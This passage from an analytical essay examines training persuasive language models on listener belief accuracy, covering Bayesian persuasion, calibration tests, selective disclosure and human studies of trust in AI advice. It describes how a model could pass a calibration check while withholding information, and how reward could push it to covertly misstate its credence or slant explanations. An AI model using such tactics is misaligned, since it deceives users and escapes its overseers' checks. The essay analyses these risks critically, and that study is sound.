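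A speaker paid for each point of movement toward "yes" gains nothing, on average, from a rational listener who shares the speaker's prior, whatever the speaker discloses. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* uses a reward of this kind, based on the change in the listener's belief. A persuader trained on it can gain, on average, only from listeners who start from a different prior or don't update rationally.

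Persuasion studies find average shifts toward the assigned side, often of 10 points or more. Many of these are shifts in agreement with policies, to which the rule doesn't apply. Even for credences, a one-directional shift does not show that the participants reasoned badly. The judge's shifts should average to zero across everything she thinks possible, but a study covers only particular claims. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor's test always raises her credence from 30% to 50%. If the defendant is innocent, the test lowers it to about 21% on average. In the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues, most of the theories were false, so good evidence would have lowered belief on average.

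GPT-4o without safeguards moved people a similar distance toward whichever side the researchers told it to argue, which good evidence could not do. Participants who thought the model was arguing for what its evidence supported could reasonably have moved in either direction. Participants who knew that the researchers had picked the side would have expected fluent arguments for it and discounted them, so their credences should not have moved toward it on average. The participants therefore either did not know how the model's side was chosen or underestimated how good a case a model can make for anything.

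### Passing a calibration test while holding back

Unlike the prosecutor, many speakers are not legally required to report honestly, and their listeners can only compare past forecasts with what happened. Jain and Perchet's *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert whose audience makes this comparison. The audience takes the forecasts at face value as long as they are calibrated. Otherwise, the expert loses credibility and incurs a penalty.

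In their example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A strategic expert might prefer to say only 60% or 40%. When the true chance is 80%, this expert announces 60% two-thirds of the time and 40% otherwise, and does the reverse when it is 20%. Of the days with a 60% forecast, two-thirds then have a true chance of 80% and one-third have a true chance of 20%, so it rains on 60% of them and the forecasts pass the test. The table also gives the long-run Brier scores.

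| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 80% or 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Blurred: 60% or 40% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Exaggerated: 100% or 0% | No | 0.20 |

The exaggerating expert fails the test and still gives more accurate forecasts than the blurring expert, who passes.

Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes whose statistics stay stable over time, the forecasts an expert can issue and still pass a calibration test are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the honest ones. The expert produces these by merging some honest forecasts and announcing their average, and can choose whichever merging serves their interests. In one application, a financial app earns more when users spend longer on it. Precise forecasts build its reputation but shorten users' visits, so its best strategy is to publish forecasts that are calibrated but less precise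 than it could make them. Even an expert who knows nothing about the process can pass the test, a result Jain and Perchet take from Foster and Vohra's 1998 work.

This gives a second reason to reward accuracy rather than calibration. A speaker paid for calibration could talk listeners out of what they know, as the bridge repairs example showed, and could also withhold information. Under a strictly proper score, merging two different honest forecasts always worsens the speaker's expected score. In the rain example, the blurring expert loses 0.08 a day.

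### When there is room for only two facts

Full disclosure assumes that the speaker can pass on everything and that the listener will take it in. Suppose instead that the speaker has room for two facts about the bridge and knows four. Evidence is easiest to combine as odds, the probability that the bridge reopens by June divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the four facts are independent of each other given the outcome, each one multiplies the odds by a fixed amount:

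- The new deck is finished (multiplies the odds by 7).
- The crew works weekends (by 2).
- The lighting is arriving late (by 1/2).
- The safety inspection has no date (by 1/3).

A listener who starts at 50% has odds of 1. Hearing all four facts brings the odds to 7/3, a credence of 70%. Each cell of the table gives the credence and expected Brier score after a given message, either for this listener or for one who also started at 50% but has already heard the two discouraging facts.

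| Message | Knows none of the facts | Already knows the discouraging two |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50%, 0.25 | 14%, 0.52 |
| Deck and weekend work | 93%, 0.26 | 70%, 0.21 |
| Deck and inspection | 70%, 0.21 | 54%, 0.24 |
| Lighting and inspection | 14%, 0.52 | 14%, 0.52 |

The best message for a listener who knows nothing contains one fact from each side, because the two omitted facts offset each other. Telling this listener only the two encouraging facts, though both are true, is slightly worse than saying nothing.

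For a listener who already knows the discouraging facts, the one-sided message produces the more accurate belief. Half of the mixed message repeats what they have already heard, and it leaves them at 54%. Someone who had heard only the encouraging facts would be at 93%, and the best message for them would be the two discouraging facts. So nobody can tell whether a message was one-sided in a harmful way without knowing what the listener already believed and why.

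These figures assume that the listener takes each fact at face value. A listener who knows that the speaker picks the most accurate pair can also infer from the choice of the deck and the inspection that the omitted facts roughly cancel out. Two encouraging facts from the mayor's press office would instead suggest that it had left out discouraging ones.

In the example the speaker has already seen the facts. Chen and Waggoner analyse the harder problem of a speaker who must decide which facts to look up. Some facts are substitutes, meaning each is less valuable once the listener has the other, like a barometer reading and a cloudy sky for someone who wonders whether it will rain. Others are complements, like temperature and dew point, which indicate rain mainly when they are close together. If the facts are substitutes and the speaker can choose only a limited number, an efficient algorithm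 can find a set with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. In general, and even if all the facts are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best value without an impractical number of calculations.

Facts can be complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. As an extreme case, suppose a bridge will reopen on time if and only if parts from two suppliers fit together, and each supplier is equally likely to use metric or imperial bolts. Learning one supplier's choice leaves the credence in an on-time reopening at 50%, while learning both settles the matter. A speaker who valued facts one at a time would see no point in looking up either.

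The same case shows the limits of telling a listener only a probability. Suppose the speaker knows the first supplier's choice and the listener knows the second's. Both are at 50%, so the listener learns nothing if the speaker states only that number. If the speaker says "metric", the listener becomes certain and ends up better informed than the speaker. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior cannot hold different credences once those credences are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, discusses this theorem using an example with the same structure, and points out that the credence they agree on may still differ from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. A speaker paid for the listener's accuracy therefore has reason to give evidence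 as well as a number whenever the listener may know something the speaker doesn't.

A limit can also come from the listener. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a well-meaning speaker and a listener who finds information hard to process and may ignore some of it. It shows that full disclosure is always best only when there is a single issue. With several issues, the speaker may do better to leave something out so that the listener attends to the rest. This speaker counts only the quality of the listener's decisions and not the effort they take, much as a speaker paid by accuracy gain would. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski and colleagues, 2020) also finds that full disclosure is not optimal in a version with quadratic payoffs, and describes the information policies to which the listener would willingly give full attention.

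### What the argument assumes

Most of this depends on the listener knowing how the speaker decides what to disclose. If the judge wrongly thought the prosecutor's test never incriminates innocent people, she would be certain of guilt in 60 cases out of 100 and wrong in 30 of them. Her Brier score would be 0.30, worse than the 0.21 she would have had without an investigation.

Someone listening to a language model may well not know how it chooses what to say, like a judge who has never been told how a test works. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds training environments on Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework. The speaker model receives the true state of the world, the listener's prior and both sides' payoffs, and writes a message. A second model then picks one of seven stances on a claim taken from online debates and similar sources. The researchers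 rewarded the speaker according to how far the chosen stance favoured a target position, which is a verdict objective. After training, a small model persuaded about as well as much larger ones. In this setup, the listener model's choice depends on the message, the prior and its own payoffs, but not on any description of the speaker's strategy.

The speaker and listener must also share a prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives the example of a politician who can run a policy experiment to get more effort out of a bureaucrat. If the two share a prior, no experiment helps the politician on average. The paper then examines what happens when their priors differ.

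A speaker paid for accuracy can have a reason to withhold evidence when its prior differs from the listener's. Suppose the listener started at 20% on the bridge for no good reason and the speaker started at 50%. All four facts bring the speaker to 70% but the listener only to 37%. If the speaker leaves out the undated inspection, the listener reaches 64%, which the speaker considers much more accurate. The speaker would then be hiding a true and relevant fact to make up for what it regards as a bad starting point. If the speaker's own prior is the bad one, the listener ends up worse off. Conclusive evidence avoids this problem because it brings every listener who had not ruled out the answer to the same credence.

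A speaker may not know the listener's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) revisits the courtroom example, with an experienced judge who knows the prior probability of guilt and an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't, and looks for investigations that work well even under unfavourable priors. A speaker who aims for accuracy could ignore this problem if they had conclusive evidence and unlimited room to present it. When there is room for only two facts, the best message depends on the listener's prior, as the table showed.

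The theory also assumes a list of the possible states of the world. In the LessWrong forum post *bayesian persuasion*, an economist applied the model to persuasive AI and expected such a list to be practically impossible to draw up in most cases, even for a narrow question like how much a company's shares will rise next week. The outcomes of a yes-or-no claim are easy to list, but a rational listener also needs to know how likely each piece of evidence would be under each outcome.

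Finally, the listener must be able to trust the evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor cannot falsify or hide results. They point out that US law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and that leading medical journals publish only trials that researchers registered in advance. They also prove that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor can withhold some results, provided that the judge knows what the investigation was and can verify whatever the prosecutor reports. A speaker under the accuracy objective has less to gain from lying, but that helps only a listener who knows which objective the speaker has. A listener who doesn't know has to rely on the parts of the message they can check.

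## Real listeners, and when an honest number misleads them

A rational listener gives each piece of evidence the weight it deserves, so a speaker who wants her beliefs to be accurate does best to tell her everything. But people often give what they hear too much or too little weight, so a speaker can sometimes make their beliefs more accurate by reporting a probability other than the one it believes.

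### The shaded report

Suppose the speaker's honest credence that the bridge will reopen by June is 70%. The listener starts at 50% and treats whatever the speaker tells her as stronger evidence than it is. A simple way to model this uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If the speaker reports $r$, the listener ends up at the credence $q$ that satisfies

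$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = k\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

A listener with $k=1$ takes the reported number at face value. A listener with $k=2$ doubles its log-odds, which is the same as squaring the odds. If she hears 70%, she squares odds of 7/3 to get about 5.44, which is a credence of about 85%.

The listener squares the odds she hears, so the speaker has to report about 60% (odds of 1.53) to leave her at 70% (odds of 2.33). The accuracy objective therefore rewards the speaker most for saying 60%, even though its own credence is 70%.

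If the speaker says nothing, the listener's expected Brier score is 0.25. The honest report improves it to 0.23 and the shaded one to 0.21, so the honest report achieves about half of the possible gain. For a listener who multiplies the log-odds by more than about 2.6, the honest number is worse than silence. A listener who multiplies them by $k=3$ ends up at 93%, with an expected score of 0.26.

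Other listeners give the speaker too little weight. The table shows the credence and expected Brier score that each report produces when the evidence supports 70%.

| Report | Listener who doubles the log-odds | Listener who takes it at face value | Listener who halves the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70%, 0.21 | 60%, 0.22 | 55%, 0.23 |
| 70% (honest) | 85%, 0.23 | 70%, 0.21 | 60%, 0.22 |
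| 85% | 97%, 0.28 | 85%, 0.23 | 70%, 0.21 |

A speaker that adjusts its reported probability to offset listeners' misreading has to know who is listening. If half the audience doubles the log-odds of the reported number and the other half halves them, the best single report is about 63%, which leaves the first group at 74% and the second at 57%.

Shading also works only if the listener doesn't know about it. If she learns that the speaker turns 70% into 60%, she will read "60%" as 70%, overreact to that, and end up at 85% again. A speaker that expected this would have to report 55%, and after another round of the same reasoning, 53%. The reports would bunch up near 50% and become useless to anyone who took them literally.

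The speaker's own number may also be off. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Suppose the claims to which the speaker gives 70% come true only 60% of the time. A speaker trained on outcomes would learn to report about 55%, because that brings the overreacting listener to 60%. Going from 70% to 60% corrects the speaker's own overconfidence, as any honest forecaster should. Going on to 55% misstates the corrected credence to offset the listener's error. The reward reinforces both changes without distinguishing between them.

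### How people read a model's confidence

The doubling listener is hypothetical, but experiments have found that people misjudge how reliable a model's answers are. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The participants could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers.

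With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated how likely the answers to multiple-choice questions were to be right. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each picked at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' ratings were higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

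In a second experiment, the researchers had the models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A speaker under the accuracy objective can therefore also raise or lower a listener's credence by changing the length of an explanation, without changing the evidence.

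To simulate wording that always matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where it did. In those ratings, people were less overconfident and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose an answer themselves, their choices did not become more accurate. Someone who learns that a model is probably wrong still doesn't know which of the other three options is right. The researchers picked questions covering a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, so people may overestimate models less in ordinary use.

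Listeners can even misread which side the speaker is on. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025), 304 people rated claims on a slider, read an AI response, and rated the claims again. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed beliefs the most. But in surprisingly many trials, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood it. This happened more when the AI sounded unsure.

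The overreaction can be much larger than in the bridge example. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students reasoning questions with two possible answers and then had GPT-4.5 argue for an assigned answer. The final conversation of the first experiment was about a question the student felt unsure of. The model argued against the student's answer and was right about half the time. The students' average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%.

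On the researchers' scale, 0% means complete uncertainty, so these figures correspond to average credences of about 60% and 88%. For a student who held exactly those credences, the expected Brier score would have worsened from 0.26 to 0.42. This conversion is rough because it ignores differences between students, but the direction is clear. The model, which was instructed to persuade, made students much more confident but no more accurate.

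### Advice that researchers miscalibrated on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, built something close to the shaded report. They gave people questions with two possible answers, such as which art period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed or whether an online comment was sarcastic. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the "AI" advice marked on the same slider, and could then move their own mark. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and it was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated.

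People changed their response only about half the time, even though the advice was more accurate than they were. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would change their response and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would minimise the log loss of this simulated person's final answer. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so the method optimised the accuracy objective for the simulated person. The resulting display exaggerated the advice's confidence, showing considerable confidence even when the advice barely favoured one answer.

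The researchers tested this display on new American participants, 50 for each of four tasks, and gave half of them the unmodified advice. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants on two tasks, the exaggerated advice raised final accuracy by 5.2 points more than the honest advice did. The difference was 8.5 points for the paintings and 1.7 for the cities.

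These results show that people gave more right answers, but not that their credences became more accurate. The confidence measure counted confidence in a right answer as positive and in a wrong one as negative, which is a form of the linear score and so rewards overshooting. Exaggeration also helped partly because the advice was better than the participants' own judgment, and gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead the user and do not recommend it for practical use.

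*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) found a benefit from the opposite distortion. In this preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Each participant first judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each one. They then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged cells without the AI or the answers, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

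All the predictions came from one image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, but different groups saw them in different forms:

- The original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model, with a calibration error of 0.036.
- Recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly near 0% or 100% and had a calibration error of 0.005.
- The predicted category alone, with no probability.

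Only the cautious display improved the participants' own calibration. Calibration error in the group that saw it fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while it stayed roughly the same in the other two groups. The participants had started out far too confident. According to the curve the researchers fitted, when a typical participant in the cautious-display group rated cells 90% likely to be blasts, only about two-thirds of them were. After the cautious display, this rose to about three-quarters.

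In Murphy's split of the Brier score, this group's calibration error slightly exceeded its resolution before it saw the AI, so its Brier score was about 0.255, a little worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% for every cell. Afterwards it was about 0.22. All three groups became 3 to 4 points better at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them. The people who saw the cautious display seem to have learned to be less certain in general, without learning which cells deserved more doubt. They were novices doing one task in one session, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other judgments.

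The two experiments favour opposite distortions because they measured people at different times. While the AI's number is on the screen, exaggeration can get people to use good advice they would otherwise neglect. Once the AI is gone, people who have copied its certainty are left with more confidence than their own ability supports. Anyone who simply adopted the classifier's numbers would have scored about 0.03 better on the Brier score with the recalibrated display. An accuracy objective must therefore specify when to score the listener, because a speaker has reason to show different numbers depending on whether the scoring is immediate or a month later.

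### Learning which adviser to trust

If people could learn how reliable a speaker is, they might correct their overreaction, and the speaker would have less reason to shade the number. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Participants discussed four questions with a model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how much participants relied on the model in a fifth conversation.

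The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often students in the conversation groups gave up their correct answer.

| | Model was right on the first four questions | Model was wrong on the first four questions |
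|---|---|---|
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |
| Students learned the right answer after each question | 67% | 21% |

Without feedback, the consistently wrong model did no worse than the consistently right one. It led by 10 points, which could be due to chance. In the second experiment, which ended with a question the student felt unsure about, the rates were 90% and 89%. With feedback, students clearly learned to tell the models apart.

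After watching the model be right four times, 67% of these students followed it to a wrong answer on a question they had been almost certain about. Feedback taught them how often the model was right but didn't help them notice when it was wrong. When there are only two options, a model that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because a listener who knows its record can pick the other answer. Yet even with feedback, about a fifth of the students followed the always-wrong model.

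Trust in the models generally started high and fell only when students saw errors. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won agreement in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%. GPT-5 was far more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one (90% against 55%), but the record made little difference for the human advisers.

Across all four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when the listener already had a confident opinion. The researchers estimated that the model was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for a true answer than for a false one if the listener was 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive if the listener was 50% confident. This fits the earlier studies of conspiracy theories and news videos. People without a confident opinion also have the most to gain from an accurate speaker.

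### Keeping the number honest

One proposed solution requires the speaker to state its honest credence and lets the accuracy reward shape only the explanation. To enforce this, a developer needs to know the model's credence separately from what it tells the listener. They could read the probabilities the model gives to each answer, as Steyvers and colleagues did, or ask the model the same question in a conversation with no listener to influence.

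In the bridge example, the speaker would say "70%" and then look for an explanation that keeps the listener from jumping to 85%. It could point out that the bridge would still be closed in June in three out of ten such cases, or mention that people who hear this figure tend to become too sure. Both give her a reason for caution that she can examine.

An explanation that left out the finished deck and dwelt on the late lighting would earn the same reward. It would offset her overreaction by misleading her about the evidence, and a check on the stated number would not catch it. The reward could also favour shorter explanations, because longer ones raise confidence. Requiring an honest number removes the plainest form of shading but moves some of the incentive to shade into the explanation. The rule therefore also needs to require that the explanation represent the evidence fairly, which is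 much harder to check than a number.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* proposes a different separation, between the model's calibrated probability, which should remain available and accurately disclosed, and any signal altered for teaching, which should be explicit about its purpose. The paper rejects covert misreporting, even though the cautious display in its own experiment worked best. A training program for doctors could then show a deliberately cautious probability, labelled as such, next to the calibrated one. The experiment did not test whether people would still learn from a display with that label.

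Developers could also replace vague words with numbers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured how confident 13 models were when they used phrases such as "it is likely that". They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting how often its other answers contradicted that sentence. The confidence behind each phrase was fairly stable within one set of questions, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When they applied the confidence levels from one set of questions to a different set, the error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29.

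The ranking of most models' phrases was fairly consistent across tasks, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A listener who learned what "probably" means from a model's trivia answers could therefore misread it in the model's medical answers. A number avoids this problem, but Liu and Cohan cite several studies in which verbal expressions of confidence helped people judge a model's credibility better than numbers did.

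People can also give advice the wrong weight when its confidence is stated as a number. Participants in a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues saw the confidence as an exact position on a slider and still underused it. Unlike "70%", a frequency such as "seven of the last ten repairs like this one finished on time" lets the listener ask which repairs the speaker counted and whether they resemble this one. This helps only if the frequency is real, because a speaker that rephrases its hunch as "seven in ten" is claiming a track record that does not exist.

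Feedback on past accuracy is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed only four rounds to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one, but those models were either always right or never right. Distinguishing a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time would take many more questions. Jones and colleagues also note that on many topics people get feedback late, in a form that is hard to interpret, or not at all.

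Feedback may do less to teach people how far to move. The novices in the blood cell experiment learned the truth after each of their first 100 judgments and remained badly overconfident. In the bridge case, a listener could use a summary of how often people like her were right, for example that those who ended up at 85% after talking to this speaker were right 70% of the time. A developer would have to record people's beliefs and wait for the outcomes to compile this summary, but it would correct her overreaction openly.

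### Whether shading is manipulation

The most serious objection to the accuracy objective concerns the listener's autonomy, her right to make up her own mind by her own lights. It can be stated as an argument with four premises:

1. A speaker under the accuracy objective will sometimes change a listener's credence by means other than giving her evidence and its honest opinion.
2. She would not endorse those means if she knew about them.
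3. Changing someone's beliefs by means she would not endorse is manipulation.
4. Manipulating her is wrong even if her beliefs become more accurate.

The shaded report shows that the speaker has a motive to use such means, and a sufficiently capable speaker would do so unless its training prevented it. A defender can reply that no speaker relies on evidence alone, since every message has some length, order and tone, and these affect what people believe even if no one chose them for that purpose. This reply justifies choosing between two honest explanations, but not giving a false report of the speaker's credence, because the speaker can always avoid doing that.

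Some listeners might object to being given adjusted numbers, but someone who knows that she overreacts to numbers might ask for ones adjusted to offset this, much as some people set their watches five minutes fast. However, once she knows the rule for adjusting them, she can undo the correction, and then she overreacts again. Her permission also doesn't extend to anyone else, so a friend who reads the same "60%" over her shoulder gets a wrong number without having agreed to it.

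Defining manipulation as influence a person wouldn't endorse is probably too broad. A smoker might not want his doctor to show him his own scan, but the scan is relevant evidence. A narrower definition would count influence as manipulative if it works only while the listener is unaware of it. The shaded report meets this definition, since it stops working once the listener learns of the shading. A clear explanation of what 70% means does not, because it works at least as well when she knows why the speaker included it. This definition lets a developer keep much of the accuracy objective and still rule out the shading.

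Epistemic paternalism bears on the premise that accuracy cannot justify manipulation. It is the view that it can be right to interfere with how people get information, without consulting them, so that their beliefs become more accurate. Alvin Goldman named the view in a 1991 paper, using the rules of evidence in American courts as an example. A judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, if jurors are likely to give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the view in a 2013 book, arguing in part that people are too confident in their own judgment to accept the help they need.

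Their arguments give the shaded report only limited support. The judge withholds evidence under published rules, after hearing lawyers for both sides, and tells the jury nothing false, whereas the shaded report is a private misstatement. Ahlstrom-Vij also requires good evidence that the interference leaves everyone it affects at least as well off in their beliefs, and some of them better off. The report of 60% fails this test if any listener takes it at face value, because that listener ends up at 60% instead of 70%. A paternalist could more easily defend leaving out a fact that nearly everyone misreads, provided the speaker has a public policy of doing so.

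The speaker could instead inform her without trying to persuade her, giving her the evidence and its own credence in a form she can understand and leaving the conclusion to her. This has advantages even for someone who cares only about accuracy. The speaker may be wrong, as Moore's results suggest it often is when confident, and a listener who has seen the evidence may notice. She may also have information that the speaker lacks. And when millions of people ask the same model and it moves each of them toward its own credence, they all end up with the same mistakes.

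However, informing people can still leave them with inaccurate beliefs. Students who could not tell a good argument from a bad one had all the model's reasoning in front of them. A speaker that presents the evidence but ignores what listeners conclude from it cannot discover that its explanations mislead. The accuracy objective can provide that check without permitting deception. A developer could generate several explanations that all state the honest credence and represent the evidence fairly, then choose the one that leaves listeners with the most accurate beliefs. The listener in the example might still end up at 78% instead of 70%, and the developer would accept that error rather than deceive her.

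### What developers' rules say

OpenAI has published rules for its models on both uncertainty and influence. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI says that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" among the spec's user-level rules, and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, a default that users and developers can override. The original version went further on influence. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, its defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, that would rule out both the accuracy objective and the verdict objective.

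In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. It also tells Claude not to influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning. It suggests a test close to the narrower definition of manipulation above: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

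Reporting 60% breaks both companies' rules. A model that says 70%, explains the evidence fairly and leaves its listener 85% confident appears to follow all of them. The rules cover what the model says and how it tries to influence people, but they set no standard for how accurate the user's belief should be afterwards.

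## Questions with no known answer

Developers who want to hold a model accountable for the accuracy of its users' beliefs need something to compare those beliefs with, and what they can use depends on the question. Uncertain questions come in four kinds, and the bridge raises all four.

| Kind of question | Example | What a developer can compare the listener's credence with |
|---|---|---|
| The answer exists, but the speaker does not know it | Did last week's inspection find the bridge's bearings sound? | The answer, once someone looks it up |
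| The answer will arrive soon | Will the bridge reopen by June? | The outcome, after a short wait |
| The answer will arrive too late to train or test on, or never | Will the bridge still carry traffic in 2100? How many shops would have survived without the closure? | Only a substitute |
| There is no fact to be right about | Should the city have spent the money on buses instead? | Nothing |

### When an answer exists or will soon arrive

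The inspectors have already reached their finding, so in one sense the only right credence in sound bearings is 0 or 1, but a speaker who doesn't know the finding can't tell which to aim for. Suppose 100 bridges have shown the same outward signs as this one, and 70 of them had sound bearings. A speaker who can't tell the bridges apart would say the same thing about each, so listeners who start out alike would end up with the same credence every time. As with the June reopening, their average Brier score is best, at 0.21, when that credence is 70%, the probability that the evidence supports.

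The remaining 0.21 has a different source in each case. One phone call to the inspector would bring it to zero for the bearings, but nobody in March can do that for the reopening. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, between uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and randomness in the event itself. They note that a perfect system would answer every mathematics problem with full confidence, but no system could do that for the weather. A speaker rewarded for accuracy has reason to look up whatever it can before it says 70%.

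Some answers exist but are expensive to obtain, such as whether a published experiment would replicate, and the developer needn't obtain them all. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper score still rewards honest reporting when the person being scored knows only that their answer might be checked. A developer could pay for the answers to a random tenth of the questions and reward the speaker on those alone, provided the speaker can't tell in advance which ones they are.

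For questions that resolve within weeks, the developer mainly needs a good supply of suitable ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether a question belongs in a forecasting tournament. Its criteria are that research should change the forecast, as it would for a contested election but not for a coin flip, and that the answer should not be almost certain in advance. These criteria suit the accuracy objective, because a speaker can do little to improve a listener's credence in a coin flip beyond bringing it to 50%.

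When questions are open-ended, the score needs an extra penalty for wrong answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) prompts a model for an answer and a probability $p$ that the answer is right. The model receives $-(1-p)^2$ if it is right and $-(1+p^2)$ if it is wrong. Without the extra 1 for wrong answers, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and assigning it a probability of 0%.

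### What "the right probability" means for a single event

A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, but it still gives some evidence about who forecast better. For example, one person might put the chance that a closed bridge will reopen at 70%, and another at 90%. If it stays closed, the first person gave that outcome three times the probability the second did. If it reopens, the second gave it about 1.3 times the probability the first did.

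The right probability here is relative to a body of evidence. The inspector's might be 100% while the speaker's is 70%, and neither is mistaken. The accuracy objective doesn't require the probability to be a physical chance, a property of the bridge and its builders, and that reading would make little sense for the bearings. Dai and colleagues define the true probability of an event as its probability given the text of the question, and treat it as unobservable. With a proper score, a developer can reward accuracy based on outcomes without knowing the true probability.

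To test whether a speaker has made listeners better calibrated, researchers have to pool questions, as Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score does. Mixing subjects in a pool can hide errors that offset each other. Suppose listeners give 70% credence to each of 100 claims about bridges and 100 claims about elections, and 90 of the bridge claims but only 50 of the election claims come true. The listeners look perfectly calibrated, because 140 of the 200 claims come true. Their Brier score is 0.21, but it would have been a better 0.17 if they had held the bridge claims at 90% and the election claims at 50%.

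The solution is to split the pool into narrower groups, but it is unclear which groups to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose that 60% of the region's 300 recent bridge repairs finished on time. This contractor did 40 of them and finished 85% on time. Four of those 40 began in winter, as this one did, and two of the four were late. All three frequencies are correct, but they suggest different credences that this repair will finish on time, namely 60%, 85% and 50%.

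Narrower classes are more relevant but contain fewer cases. A frequency counted over $n$ cases has an expected squared error of $s(1-s)/n$, where $s$ is the underlying rate. That gives an error of about 3 points for the region's 300 repairs, about 6 for the contractor's 40, and as much as 25 for the four winter repairs. Switching from the regional rate to the contractor's is worthwhile if the two really differ by more than about 5 points, which looks likely. Switching to the winter rate is risky, and a sensible forecaster would choose a figure between 50% and 85%, closer to the one based on more cases.

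The evidence alone doesn't determine the correct reference class. Under the accuracy objective, the practical question is which way of choosing classes has scored best on earlier questions. Somebody still has to decide which earlier questions count, which is also a choice of reference class, but hundreds of outcomes bear on that choice.

### The price of a wrong substitute

Questions about the year 2100 have no outcomes to pool yet. A developer can still train a speaker by scoring listeners against a proxy target, a probability that stands in for the unknown answer. If the proxy is $t$ and the listener's credence is $q$, the penalty is $(q-t)^2$, which is smallest at $q=t$. Training therefore rewards the speaker for moving the listener to the proxy, whatever the evidence supports. If the evidence supports a probability $p$, adopting the proxy instead worsens the listener's expected Brier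 score against the true answer by $(t-p)^2$. For example, a proxy of 40% for a claim that deserves 70% raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

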